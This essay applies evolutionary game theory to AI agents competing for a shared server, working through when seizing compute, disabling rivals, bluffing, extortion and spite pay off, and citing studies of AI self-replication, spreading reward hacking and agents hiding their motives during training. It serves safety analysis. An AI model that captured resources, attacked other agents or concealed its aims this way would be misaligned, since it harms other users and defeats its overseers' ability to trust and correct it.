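# Which strategies win when AI agents compete for resources and can disable their rivals

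## The question and the terms it needs

AI agents are programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. When several of them draw on the same limited supply of computing power, money or access, some ways of behaving spread and others disappear. Which ones spread is a question for game theory and evolutionary biology as much as for AI safety research. Suppose four agents share a server that yields 100 units of computing an hour. Each can use its equal share of 25 units. It can also seize more, spend some of its units guarding the rest, or disable a rival.

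Suppose each of the four agents has enough work to use 40 units. Together they could use 160, but the server yields only 100. This is scarcity, meaning that the agents together want more of a resource than there is. Such scarcity already exists in practice. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) lists charging slots, relay bandwidth and traffic priority among the finite resources for which AI agents in everyday devices compete, and notes that every attempt to reach the resource uses battery power or computing cycles, or causes wear. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case much like the server, in which three agents need hours on the same graphics processors, earn money as they complete phases of a project, and may pay a fee for priority.

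Resource capture means taking control of a resource so that others can no longer use it. An agent that runs 40 units' worth of jobs in one hour has only used those units, because the next hour's 100 are open to everyone again. An agent that changes the server's schedule to give itself 40 units every hour from now on has captured them. Capture doesn't require breaking a rule, since buying up priority for the whole day has the same effect. Disabling a rival means removing it from the contest, temporarily or permanently. An agent that loses units to capture can still take them back, but a disabled agent can't, and it also loses its claim to a share. How many of its 25 freed units go to the attacker depends on how the server divides them among the remaining agents.

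The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the term "agent" for an AI that can make plans, adapt over many steps and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight. A broader definition is more useful here because much of the evidence about fights over resources comes from simpler systems, including short programs that copy themselves inside a simulated computer. Two modern kinds of agent are reinforcement learners and language-model agents. A developer trains a reinforcement learner by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward the actions that scored well. A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with tools attached and freedom to act over many steps. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual construction, in which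 code called scaffolding connects the model to a memory, a web browser and a computer interface.

A strategy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation it may meet. "Always seize" is a strategy, and so is "use 25 units each hour, or more if a neighbour took more than 25 in the last hour". A payoff is what an agent gains or loses from an encounter, measured in the resource at stake. An agent that seizes 15 units and uses 5 in the attempt has a payoff of 10. An optimizer is an agent that searches for the actions that score best on some goal, or a process that does so without any agent conducting it.

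### Four routes of selection

Selection is any process that makes more successful strategies more common. It requires variation, heredity and differential propagation, three conditions that Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tried to meet experimentally in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. On the server, this means that agents must behave differently from one another, new agents must resemble the ones they came from, and agents that do well must leave more successors than those that do badly. Agents can compete without selection. Four fixed programs that nobody updates or replaces could compete for the same 100 units for years without any strategy becoming more common. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish competitive pressure from selection pressure because agents can compete even when they have no way to adapt.

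Payoffs also need a link to the number of agents following each strategy. In biology, the prize stands for extra reproductive success, which provides that link. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains that in a cultural setting the modeller has to supply another interpretation of payoffs. Forty units of computing an hour make a strategy more common only if something turns those units into more agents that follow it. Reproduction, training, copying and customers' choices can each do this.

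Reproduction of programs is the most direct route. An agent with spare units starts another copy of itself, the copy may differ slightly, and copies that win units start further copies. For advanced AI, people still control most of this process. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that this will continue at first, since humans allocate computing power and so decide which lineages grow. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, call this a "breeder" scenario and contrast it with an "ecosystem" scenario, where selection arises in an open environment without anyone imposing it. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) cites reports of AI systems that copied themselves without explicit prompting, and of others that did so by exploiting weaknesses in the host machine, but adds that evolution did not produce these abilities. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who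 considers the danger more distant, draws much the same distinction. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he writes that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the breeder and ecosystem categories useful but hard to apply in governance until someone turns them into measurable thresholds.

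Training by reward works inside a single program. The developer lets the agent act and scores the result with a formula, and an algorithm then strengthens the tendencies that produced high scores. Psychologists described the principle long before anyone applied it to software. Wasserman (2025), in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, traces it to Edward Thorndike's cats, which learned to press a bar or slide a latch because doing so regularly got them out of a box and earned them a piece of fish. He places this selection by reinforcement alongside natural and cultural selection. *Context, Consequence, Coincidence, and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* quotes B. F. Skinner, who developed the idea, as saying that such processes occurred only in living things "or in machines made by living things". In machines, the scoring formula strongly affects whether harming a rival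 is rewarded. If the reward counts only the agent's own units, harm helps only when it brings in units or protects them, whereas a reward based on the agent's lead over the other three makes any harm to them useful, even when it frees nothing. Hammond and colleagues name such relative scoring as one way that training might produce aggressive or spiteful agents.

Agents can copy a prompt, a file or a habit from one another without creating a new program. Language-model agents can load "skills", packages of instructions and code that extend what they do. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) reports over 2 million listings in a snapshot of one marketplace, where reuse mostly means copying a file and modifying it, and no registry tracks which files derive from which. Copying can also be studied in small experiments. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026),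 agents worked on programming problems in teams of 4 or 16. Each agent could open a file showing the code every teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether it was accepted or rejected, so it could copy a method that had worked for another agent.

Users and firms choose among whole products. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models this choice as imitation, in which less successful customers adopt the language model and general attitude that more successful peers chose for their assistants. Those peers can report how satisfied they are but usually cannot see the strategy their assistant follows, so a strategy can spread without any customer having examined it. Such choices can also affect reproduction. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) treats limits on deployment, computing resources and further training as ways of reducing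 the number of offspring an AI system can have.

The criteria differ from route to route, and so can the strategies they favour. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that organisms that had to compete evolved a drive to acquire resources and keep others from them, whereas people select AI for usefulness, which pushes it toward pleasing its users. This contrast is most convincing where the person who chooses the agent also bears the consequences. On a shared server, the harm falls on other users' jobs, and a firm that picks the agent that finishes its work soonest may be picking one that seizes resources.

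| Route | What becomes more common | When seizing units would spread |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of programs | Copies of the whole program | The seized units pay for more copies than the fight costs |
| Training by reward | Tendencies inside one program | The reward formula counts the gain and ignores the victim's loss |
| Copying between agents | A prompt, file or habit | Other agents can see both the gain and the method |
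| Choice by users or firms | A product | The owner gets faster work and nobody bills the owner for the damage |

The routes also work at different speeds. Training can alter an agent over many trials before any customer uses it, while customers may take months to switch. Hammond and colleagues treat the intensity of selection, meaning how quickly agents adopt successful behaviour or people replace agents, as crucial for predicting how a population will end up behaving.

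### Reasoned choices and selected strategies

A language-model agent that knows the server's rules may reason that it should attack because one rival has no defences and it would gain 25 units. Its choice is evidence of how this model responds to this description, but not that attackers become more common, since the attacker's own copies may have disabled one another a week later. Evolutionary game theory does not require players to reason. SIUE's *A very short intro to evolutionary game theory* explains that players need not be rational because differences in how well strategies do drive the system. Selection can even preserve a strictly dominated strategy, which does worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this outcome is irrational by the standards of traditional game theory.

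Selection can also produce results that look planned when nobody planned them. In Darwin's account of the fantail pigeon, which Wasserman retells, the person who first selected a bird with a slightly larger tail had no idea what its descendants would become. The breed emerged from many such choices. Similarly, a firm that keeps renewing its fastest agent may not foresee what its choices will produce.

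Pilgrim and colleagues designed their experiment to isolate this kind of blind selection. Twenty language-model agents answer arithmetic questions for currency over 25 rounds. They differ only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each task. When an agent's balance falls below zero, it leaves the population and a new agent replaces it, using an altered copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learn how the market pays, receive no feedback and have no memory, so they can't be strategising. Behaviour can still change, either because the market removes some prompts and multiplies others or because the model that rewrites the prompts is biased. To separate these causes, the researchers added a neutral condition in which two agents leave at random each round and the parents of their replacements are also chosen at random.

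Outside such a design, reasoning and selection usually operate together, and it may not be possible to tell them apart from behaviour alone. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to an earlier essay on how training shapes the motives of AI systems, explains that quite different motives can produce identical behaviour in training, because each leads to whatever training rewards. After release, those motives can produce very different behaviour. For example, two server agents might have the same training record of leaving rivals alone, one because attacks reduce its reward and the other because it is waiting until it has more to gain. The post also acknowledges that its model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might turn out to be the main cause of what AI systems pursue.

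### Three meanings of winning

A claim that a strategy "wins" can mean that it gained the most resources, that it has the largest share of the population, or that it survived. Suppose that after a month one agent takes 60 of the server's 100 units every hour and is the only program of its kind. A second uses a modest share, and customers have installed it on 200 other servers. A third holds five well-guarded units and is still running after the operator has shut down the other two on this machine. The first agent's strategy wins on resources, the second's on population share, and the third's on survival.

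Some experiments separate survival from other kinds of success. *The Energy Society* (2026) reports how much energy each agent earns per unit spent and, separately, how many of 30 rounds it stays active. An agent that has shut down can return if another donates energy to it. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) compares a world in which agents can die with one in which all of them survive but only some reproduce. In the second world, a strategy can lose its share of the population even though no agent dies.

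Measuring population share also requires deciding what to count. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) counts lineages. A lineage is a population of copies of one agent, such as the deployed instances of a model family or the successive versions of a configuration. All the copies follow the same policy and face the same situation in each generation, so good and bad luck affect the whole lineage at once. Long-run growth therefore determines which lineage prevails, and the average multiplier per generation can be misleading. Suppose a lineage is equally likely to triple or shrink to a tenth of its size in each generation. Its average multiplier is (3 + 0.1) / 2 = 1.55, but one good and one bad generation together leave 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 of the original number. The lineage dwindles toward nothing, while a rival that grows by 5% every generation takes over. Attacking other agents could be a similar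 gamble, bringing large gains until an operator discovers the method and deletes every copy that uses it.

The evidence comes from mathematical models, experiments, deployed software and arguments about advanced AI. Mathematical models give conditions, such as how few resources an attack must use before attackers spread. Their conclusions are certain if the assumptions hold, but no model can establish that they hold on a real server. Experiments test such conditions in small worlds, with evolved programs, reinforcement learners or language-model agents. Pilgrim and colleagues defend the simplicity of their experiment by arguing that a more realistic setting would make it harder to tell which feature caused what. The drawback is that the experimenter chooses the prizes and the weapons, and an agent that finds "attack" on a short menu of actions may choose it more readily than one that had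 to think of it. Deployed software shows what happens outside experiments, with real stakes and victims, but the records are patchy, several kinds of selection operate at once, and nobody can rerun events with one thing changed. Arguments about advanced AI concern agents that do not exist yet, and they depend most on whether conditions found elsewhere will carry over.

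## Evolutionary models of fighting over a resource

The best-known mathematical model of fighting over a resource is the Hawk-Dove game, which biologists devised in the 1970s to explain why animals of the same species rarely fight to the death. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer hold back when a rival turns away and exposes its side. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) objected to the accepted explanation, which was that unrestrained fighting would endanger the species. They argued that selection acts mainly on individuals, so restraint must benefit the individual that shows it, and they looked for conditions under which it does. Their reasoning requires only a prize, a penalty for losing a fight, and a link between payoffs and the number of agents that follow each strategy, so the contestants don't have to be animals.

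### Hawks and doves

Suppose two agents on the shared server both want the same block of 40 units. A hawk attacks and keeps fighting until the rival retreats or one of them suffers an injury. A dove makes its claim without attacking, and retreats at once if the rival attacks. Two hawks have equal chances of winning, and the loser pays 100 units in lost work and repairs. Two doves also have equal chances of getting the block, but the loser pays nothing. With V for the value of the prize and C for the cost of injury, the average payoffs to the agent on the left are:

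| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −30 | V = 40 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 20 |

Maynard Smith and Price compared five more complicated strategies by computer. The two-strategy table appears in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976).

Each strategy spreads when it is rare, so the population settles at a mix of the two. A lone hawk among doves earns 40 per encounter while the doves earn 20, and a lone dove among hawks earns 0 while the hawks lose 30. If p is the share of hawks and agents meet at random, a hawk earns −30p + 40(1 − p), or 40 − 70p, on average, and a dove earns 20(1 − p). These payoffs are equal, at 12, when p is 0.4. In general, the share of hawks settles at V/C, provided that the harm from injury (C) exceeds the value of the prize (V).

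If all agents were doves, each would earn 20 units per encounter, so the presence of hawks lowers every agent's average payoff by 8. With 40 percent hawks, 16 percent of encounters are between two hawks. Each of these fights destroys 100 units, or 50 per participant, which makes the average loss 16 percent of 50, or 8 units per agent per encounter.

The replicator equation describes how the population gets there. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, derived it from the assumption that the followers of each strategy multiply at a rate equal to their payoff. The share of hawks then changes at the rate

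dp/dt = p × (average payoff of hawks − average payoff of the population).

A version with separate generations is easier to work through by hand. Suppose every agent would leave 100 copies if it never met a rival, and that each unit it wins adds one copy and each unit it loses removes one. When 10 percent of the agents are hawks, a hawk leaves 133 copies and a dove 118, so the share of hawks rises to 11.1 percent in the next generation. When 70 percent are hawks, a hawk leaves 91 copies and a dove 106, so the share falls to 66.7 percent. Taylor and Jonker note that the same rule can describe agents that don't reproduce but switch to whatever strategy is doing well.

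Maynard Smith and Price also introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, which, once common, can't be displaced by a few agents doing something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the formal test, which a strategy must pass against every alternative. It passes if it earns more against itself than the alternative earns against it. If those payoffs are equal, it must earn more against the alternative than the alternative earns against itself. The second condition matters because a rare newcomer that ties can become more common by chance until it starts meeting copies of itself.

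Fighting 40 percent of the time passes this test. Against this mixture, a pure hawk, a pure dove and another agent using the mixture all earn 12, so the tie-breaker applies. The mixture wins it because it loses only 12 against pure hawks, while hawks lose 30 against each other, and it earns 28 against pure doves, while doves earn 20 against each other. A population can reach the same balance with 40 percent permanent hawks and 60 percent permanent doves, or with identical agents that each attack in 40 percent of their encounters. Fights are equally common in both cases, so distinguishing them requires information about individual agents' strategies.

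The stable mix of hawks and doves disappears when an injury takes away less than the prize is worth. If the prize is worth 40 units and the loser of a fight loses 30, two hawks average (40 − 30)/2 = 5 each. A dove facing a hawk still gets 0, so attacking is the better reply to both hawks and doves, and hawks take over the population. Every agent then averages 5, whereas agents in a population of doves would average 20. The average payoff is lowest when the loss from injury equals the value of the prize. It is 12 when the loss is 100, 4 when the loss is 50 (with 80 percent hawks), and 0 when the loss is 40. It rises again as the loss falls below 40, because everyone already fights and each fight destroys less.

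### Retaliation

Doves can't punish an attack, but some of the animals Maynard Smith and Price simulated could. They ran 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies. A contestant could use safe tactics, use dangerous ones or retreat. Each dangerous move had a 10 percent chance of seriously injuring the opponent. The payoff was 60 for winning and −100 for a serious injury, with small adjustments for scratches and time saved. "Hawk" always used dangerous tactics. "Mouse" never did, and fled when attacked. "Bully" attacked but backed down if the opponent kept fighting back. "Retaliator" used safe tactics unless attacked and then responded in kind. "Prober-Retaliator" did the same but occasionally attacked to see whether the opponent would resist.

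In a population of Retaliators, each averaged 29.0 per contest, while an invading Hawk lost an average of 18.1. The Hawk did well only against animals that wouldn't fight back, averaging 80.0 against Mice. The server's payoffs also favor Retaliators, which gain 20 per encounter with one another, while an invading Hawk loses 30. The share of encounters that become fights falls from 16 percent to zero, even though every agent is ready to fight.

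Mice can undermine this peace. Mice also earn 29.0 against Retaliators, and Retaliators earn 29.0 against Mice, so Retaliators don't strictly meet either condition for stability against them. The number of Mice can drift upward because nobody attacks and nobody needs to retaliate. Maynard Smith and Price calculated that once Mice exceed 7 percent of the population, Prober-Retaliators replace Retaliators as the main type. The software equivalent of a Mouse is an agent whose owner saved money by leaving out its defences during a long period without attacks.

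Besides retaliation, a mixture of Hawks and Bullies is a possible outcome. Maynard Smith and Parker report that Gale and Eaves later found this mixture to be stable under the 1973 payoffs. It is about 58 percent Hawks, and the average payoff is roughly 20 per contest. The same weapons and prizes can therefore produce a peaceful population or a violent one, depending on which strategies were common at the start.

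The ability to retaliate is no longer an advantage when weapons are very effective, because the first blow usually disables the agent it hits. Maynard Smith and Price considered raising the chance of serious injury from a single dangerous move from 10 to 90 percent, and concluded that striking first would then be advantageous and Hawk would become stable.

### Respect for possession

Agents can also avoid fights by letting a visible difference between them decide who gets the prize. In the strategy biologists call Bourgeois, for example, an agent fights for a block of units if it arrived first and retreats if it arrived second. If each agent is equally often the owner and the newcomer, Bourgeois agents average 20 against each other, and the share of their encounters that become fights is again zero. A hawk that meets them wins 40 from newcomers but loses an average of 30 against owners, so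 it averages 5. A dove averages 10. According to a University of Maryland lecture slide that gives the general payoffs for all three strategies, Bourgeois is stable whenever the loss from injury exceeds the value of the prize.

This rule can work even if owners are no stronger than newcomers and value the prize no more. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, compares it to tossing a coin. He cites an experiment on hamadryas baboons in which a male that had watched another male pair with a female left the pair alone. When the experimenter later reversed the males' roles with a second female, the male that paired with her first again kept her. Mathematically, the opposite rule works just as well, because if every owner retreats and every newcomer attacks, an agent that breaks the pattern also ends up in costly fights.

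A more serious difficulty is that the rule itself changes V and C. *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* (Grafen, 1987) considers animals that can breed only on a territory, when territories last a long time and vacancies are rare. If everyone respects ownership, a territory is worth more because its owner keeps it for longer. An animal without one has almost no prospect of breeding, so it loses very little even if a fight kills it. V rises and C falls toward zero, so the condition that made respect stable no longer holds. Grafen calls this the "desperado effect". It arises whenever a rule makes some contestants lose every time. A rule that favours older animals avoids it, because young animals can win when they are older and so have something to lose by fighting.

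Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, calculated these feedbacks instead of treating V and C as fixed. In their model, animals without a territory either wait for an owner to die or challenge a living one, and a fight may kill the loser. Full respect for owners is stable when fighting is dangerous and owners often die of other causes, because outsiders then do better by waiting. Universal fighting is stable when owners live long, outsiders die young and outsiders rarely find another territory to try. In an intermediate outcome, owners always defend and outsiders sometimes attack. The rule that owners give way remains mathematically possible, but a population that starts by fighting over everything is most likely to end with complete or partial respect for owners.

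On a server, a queue in which every job eventually reaches the front resembles the rule based on age. Permanent reservations for the first four agents resemble Grafen's territories. If a fifth agent's owner will delete it unless it finds units by evening, it loses little by attacking, no matter how well the others have followed the rule until then.

### The war of attrition

In some contests, agents can't injure each other. For example, two agents may keep requesting the same block of units, each using up time and power, until one gives up. Maynard Smith and Price modelled such contests in 1973 and found the stable strategy, and Maynard Smith analysed them more fully in 1974. In this model, called the war of attrition, both sides' losses grow with the length of the contest.

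No fixed limit on how much an agent will spend is stable. If the prize is worth 40 units and every agent gives up after spending 15, an agent that holds out slightly longer wins every contest and gains 25, while the others average 5. Higher limits therefore spread. Once the limit exceeds 20 units, agents lose more on average than they gain, and one that gives up immediately does better. The stable strategy is to quit at random with a constant probability per unit spent, which is one in forty for this prize. The expected gain from holding out slightly longer then equals the extra spending, so no other limit does better. Under this strategy, about 37 percent of agents are willing to spend more than the prize is worth.

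Under this strategy, each side spends 20 units on average and has a one-in-two chance of winning 40, so its expected payoff is zero. Maynard Smith explains that such a population doesn't starve because the prize in the model is only the advantage of winning over losing, such as the effort of finding another meal, and not everything the animal eats. The model still describes great waste, even though it contains no hawks. If agents respect possession, the newcomer gives up at once and the average payoff returns to 20.

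Male dung flies provide some evidence for the model. They wait at cowpats for females, and fewer females arrive as the dung gets older. Maynard Smith and Parker report that the males' leaving times follow the predicted distribution, and that early and late leavers mate about equally often.

### Repeated play and extortion

So far the agents have had no memory of earlier encounters. If the same two agents expect to meet again, an attack in one encounter can bring a response in the next. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (Roemheld, 2013) reviews why this can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The contest over the server becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the loss from injury is smaller than the value of the prize. If an injured agent loses 30, two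 agents that hold back get 20 each, two that attack get 5 each, and a lone attacker gets 40 while its victim gets nothing.

Suppose each agent holds back until the other attacks, and from then on always attacks. If there is a 90 percent chance of another encounter after each one, holding back earns an expected total of 200. Attacking earns 40 in the first encounter and 5 in each later one, for an expected total of 85. Holding back earns more as long as the chance of another encounter is at least 57 percent. If agents met only once, with the same payoffs, hawks would take over.

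The "tit for tat" strategy reciprocates without taking permanent revenge. It cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. Roemheld recounts its success in Robert Axelrod's computer tournament, where each program played a long series of games against every other. Tit for tat tends to lose individual matches by a small margin because it never gets ahead of its opponent. It wins on total points because it gains from cooperating with many partners, while more aggressive programs do badly against one another. Repetition makes this outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it, since many other patterns of play, including constant fighting, are also self-sustaining.

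William Press and Freeman Dyson found a class of strategies that appeared to threaten this result. An extortion strategy chooses its moves at random, with probabilities that depend on the previous round. With the right probabilities, a player can force a fixed relation between its own long-run payoff and its opponent's. On the server, an extortioner could ensure that its gain above the constant-fighting payoff of 5 is always three times its rival's. The rival can then raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's even more. If the rival gives in and never attacks, it averages 12.5 and the extortioner averages 27.5. An opponent that adapts by looking for higher payoffs will find that giving in earns more than the 5 it gets from fighting.

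An extortioner's advantage depends on its opponent giving in. Roemheld sums up the evolutionary findings by saying that such mischief "is limited by its own malice". When two extortioners meet, each enforces a gain three times as large as the other's, and only payoffs of 5 each satisfy both conditions. Tit for tat keeps long-run payoffs equal, so an extortioner earns only 5 against it too. Programs that play tit for tat earn 20 from one another, so a few extortioners among them would leave fewer copies, even though they never lose a match. In any population, the more common extortioners become, the more often they meet each other and earn only 5.

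He also shows that a victim can sometimes reverse the extortion, if it can guarantee itself more than it would get from the worst outcome in which both sides act alike. The server example meets that condition when the injury cost is 100, because an agent that always retreats gets at least 0, whereas it loses 30 per encounter if both agents always fight. Extortion is therefore most dangerous to a learner that adjusts to one opponent at a time and has no better option than to comply.

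### Conflicts within a longer struggle to survive

Tit for tat can win a tournament despite losing its matches, so success in single contests can differ from success overall. This problem is larger for agents that must also find resources, keep themselves running and reproduce, because fighting takes up only part of their lives. Scheutz simulated such agents in *The Utility of Adaptation vs. Signaling Action Tendencies*, where they moved around a square area collecting resources. An agent with enough resources made an exact copy of itself, and one without enough to keep running was permanently removed.

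When agents met, each signalled how likely it was to keep fighting. Some kinds ignored the signal, such as "aggressive" agents, which never gave up, and "timid" agents, which always left. "Rational" agents compared signals and left unless their own tendency to fight was stronger, so a conflict between two of them lasted at most one round. Adaptive kinds also took turns, by becoming more persistent after a loss and less persistent after a win. Each of 40 runs began with 25 agents of one kind and 25 of another and lasted 10,000 cycles. The kinds that combined signals with turn-taking did best.

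*Cross-level Interactions Between Conflict Resolution and Survival Games*, a second paper by Scheutz, shows that changing only how agents move can change the ranking. Aggressive agents were at first the worst of the eight kinds, with none surviving against any opponent. They beat other kinds easily but got trapped in long fights among themselves, which ended only when one ran out of resources. Scheutz then made them steer away from their own kind. Some survived with mild avoidance, and with stronger avoidance they outperformed every other kind. A few rational, turn-taking opponents then remained in only some runs.

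In Hawk-Dove terms, avoidance removes the −30 from the hawk's row of the table and leaves the 40. Giving the same ability to timid agents helped them much less, and the stronger version let them beat only one other kind of agent. Two features of the simulation favoured the aggressive agents. An agent lost 350 units by leaving a conflict and only 50 by fighting another round, so their opponents lost heavily when they retreated. The area also had enough empty space for aggressive agents to keep apart. Scheutz notes that they would come into conflict with one another if they became too numerous. An attacker that can recognise its own copies over a network might avoid them without needing any space, which makes this result more worrying for software than for animals.

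### Bluffing and overconfidence

Scheutz's agents announced their real tendency to fight. An agent that could exaggerate would make rivals retreat without a fight. Maynard Smith had argued that animals shouldn't reveal how long they intend to persist in a war of attrition, because an opponent can exploit an accurate announcement. If contestants can exaggerate without penalty, they will all claim to be ready to go on forever.

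Claims about strength are different because a fight can test them. Maynard Smith and Parker found that a bluff spreads if rivals can't detect it. They then asked whether agents that see through appearances could take over a population of bluffers. Such agents gain when a rival looks equal but is really weaker or stronger. They lose when equal rivals look unequal, because they treat the contest as open when appearances would have settled it peacefully. If both situations are equally common, the clear-sighted agents can invade only when the harm from injury is less than twice the value of the prize. In the server example, the prize is worth 40 and the harm from injury is 100, a ratio of 2.5, so bluffing survives even though it is detectable, because testing a bluff is too dangerous.

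*The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (Li, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2016) models bluffing that evolves alongside overconfidence. Each player has a fixed real ability, an exaggerated ability it shows its neighbours, and an inflated belief about its own ability. It claims a resource if it believes itself stronger than its rival appears. If only one player claims the resource, it takes it and loses nothing. If both claim it, both lose some payoff and the one with more real ability wins. Players then copy the bluffing and overconfidence levels of more successful neighbours.

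Without punishment, modest bluffers disappeared first. Overconfidence then became useful, because a player surrounded by exaggerated displays would otherwise retreat too often, and bluffing and overconfidence both ended up high. When a penalty reset both traits in exposed bluffers to the lowest levels in the population, honest players persisted alongside bluffers and neither group took over. Overconfidence almost vanished when punishment was certain and conflicts were frequent. Bluffing was harder to remove, because a bluffer gains immediately whenever a rival retreats, while an overconfident player gets into fights it may lose. Players with high real ability developed more of both traits, since they could usually win if someone called their bluff.

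### Assumptions that may fail for software

The calculation that gives 40 percent hawks assumes a large population whose members meet at random. The result is different for four agents on one server if each meets the other three. With two hawks, a hawk averages 16.7 and a dove 6.7, so hawks spread. With three hawks, a hawk averages −6.7 and the dove 0, so hawks decline. The share of hawks therefore moves between 50 and 75 percent instead of settling at 40. Selection in a small group also compares an attacker with only a few rivals, and an attack lowers their average.

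Meetings between copies have the opposite effect. If an agent meets a copy of itself in one encounter out of ten and the rest are random, hawks settle at about 29 percent of the population. If copies meet in more than two encounters out of seven, hawks die out. A firm that installs the same product throughout its data centre may therefore discourage attacks without intending to, if the copies don't recognise one another.

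Agents are also unlikely to be equally strong. One may have more computing power, better access or a better-defended host. Suppose a strong agent always attacks and wins nine fights in ten. Even if injury cost only 10 units, a weaker rival that resisted would lose an average of 5, because its one-in-ten chance of winning 40 is worth 4 and its nine-in-ten chance of injury costs 9. It does better to retreat, although equally strong agents with the same stakes would all be hawks. Clear differences in strength can therefore prevent fights while giving most of the resource to the strong. Maynard Smith and Parker found that fights become more common when contestants can't judge those differences reliably, which seems likely between programs that hide their defences. Strength may also change over time. *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games* describes a model in which fighting ability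 also evolves, changing the chance of winning and the cost of losing.

Taylor and Jonker assume that each individual keeps one strategy for life and passes it on unchanged. But a developer can rewrite an agent after studying its rivals, and a language-model agent can reason about an opponent it has never met. Even without such foresight, software may change in large steps. Taylor and Jonker proved that in their continuous model, populations return to an evolutionarily stable state after a small disturbance, apart from some exceptional cases. They also gave an example with three strategies in which separate generations overshoot that state and never settle. An update that replaces every agent at once could also cause a population to overshoot and never settle. Their equation also assumes that agents don't share their winnings. They point out that a group whose members transfer gains to one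 another may destabilize a population that would be stable against individuals, and copies of an agent with a single owner could easily make such transfers.

Finally, the dove's payoff of 0 against a hawk assumes that an agent which retreats can try again later. When Maynard Smith and Price gave retreating the same payoff as serious injury, as in a species whose members fight only once for the chance to breed, Hawk became the best strategy. On the server, hawks take over once an agent loses more than 30 units by retreating, even if it still loses 100 when injured. Retreating could easily be that bad for an agent whose owner will delete it for missing a deadline. Reciprocity depends on the same assumption, because an agent that a rival has permanently disabled can't retaliate in the next round.

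## How capture and elimination change the models

In the Hawk-Dove game, fights leave the number of contestants unchanged. Disabling a rival leaves one fewer agent to share the server, so whether an attack benefits the attacker depends on how many agents there are and who gets the freed units. The server figures in this section are hypothetical.

### The value of removing a rival

Suppose N agents split R = 100 units an hour equally, and any of them can disable another for T = 10 hours by using up c = 20 units. The victim loses R/N units an hour, or TR/N in all. With four agents, the total loss is 250 units.

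If the server divides the freed share equally among the N − 1 agents still running, the attacker gains TR/(N(N − 1)). With seven agents this is 23.8 units, 3.8 more than the attack uses. With eight it is 17.9 units, less than the 20 the attack uses. If the attacker instead keeps the whole freed share, the same attack gains it TR/N, which is more than 20 units in any group of up to 49 agents.

Equal division also gives each agent a reason to wait for another to attack. In the group of seven, the five bystanders gain 23.8 units each and spend nothing, while the attacker keeps only 3.8. Everyone may hold back even though attacking would leave the attacker better off. If the attacker keeps everything, agents have no reason to wait and may hurry to attack first.

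Whether an attack is worthwhile also depends on how long the victim stays disabled. Under equal division, if the victim is down for 100 hours, attacking is worthwhile in groups of up to 22 agents. If the operator restarts disabled agents within two hours, an attacker in a group of four gains only 16.7 units, too few to make the attack worthwhile. An attacker that keeps the victim's whole share would still gain 50 units, so quick repair is a weak remedy when attackers can do this.

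### Spite and relative payoff

These calculations count only the attacker's own units. Many forms of selection compare agents with one another, as when an operator replaces whichever agent has fallen furthest behind. Selection then depends on relative payoff, which is an agent's payoff minus the average payoff of its competitors.

Under equal division, the victim of an attack loses TR/N and each of the N − 2 bystanders gains TR/(N(N − 1)), so the competitors' average falls by TR/(N(N − 1)²). Adding this fall to the attacker's own gain gives TR/(N − 1)², so the attack improves the attacker's relative payoff whenever that figure exceeds c.

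| Agents on the server | Highest cost at which attacking increases the attacker's own units | Highest cost at which it improves relative payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 83.3 | 111.1 |
| 7 | 23.8 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 17.9 | 20.4 |
| 20 | 2.63 | 2.77 |

When an attack uses up 20 units, the two tests disagree only if there are eight agents. The attacker then gains 17.9 units and ends up 2.1 poorer, but its competitors end up 2.6 poorer on average. Harming another at a loss to oneself is called spite, and selection on relative payoff favours it. The table shows that the room for spite shrinks quickly as the number of agents grows. With two agents, an attacker seeking relative advantage would give up as much as 500 units more than one seeking only its own gain, but with twenty agents the difference is a fraction of a unit.

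The biologist W. D. Hamilton reached the same result through genetics. His rule predicts that a behaviour spreads if −C + RB is positive, where C is the cost to the actor, B is the effect on others and R (here not the server's output) is their relatedness to the actor. If relatedness is measured against a whole population that includes the actor, everyone else is slightly less similar to the actor than average, so R is negative. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) give its value as −1/(N − 1) in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*. On the server with eight agents, the seven others lose a total of 17.9 units. Multiplying −17.9 by −1/7 gives a benefit of 2.6, which outweighs the attacker's cost of 2.1.

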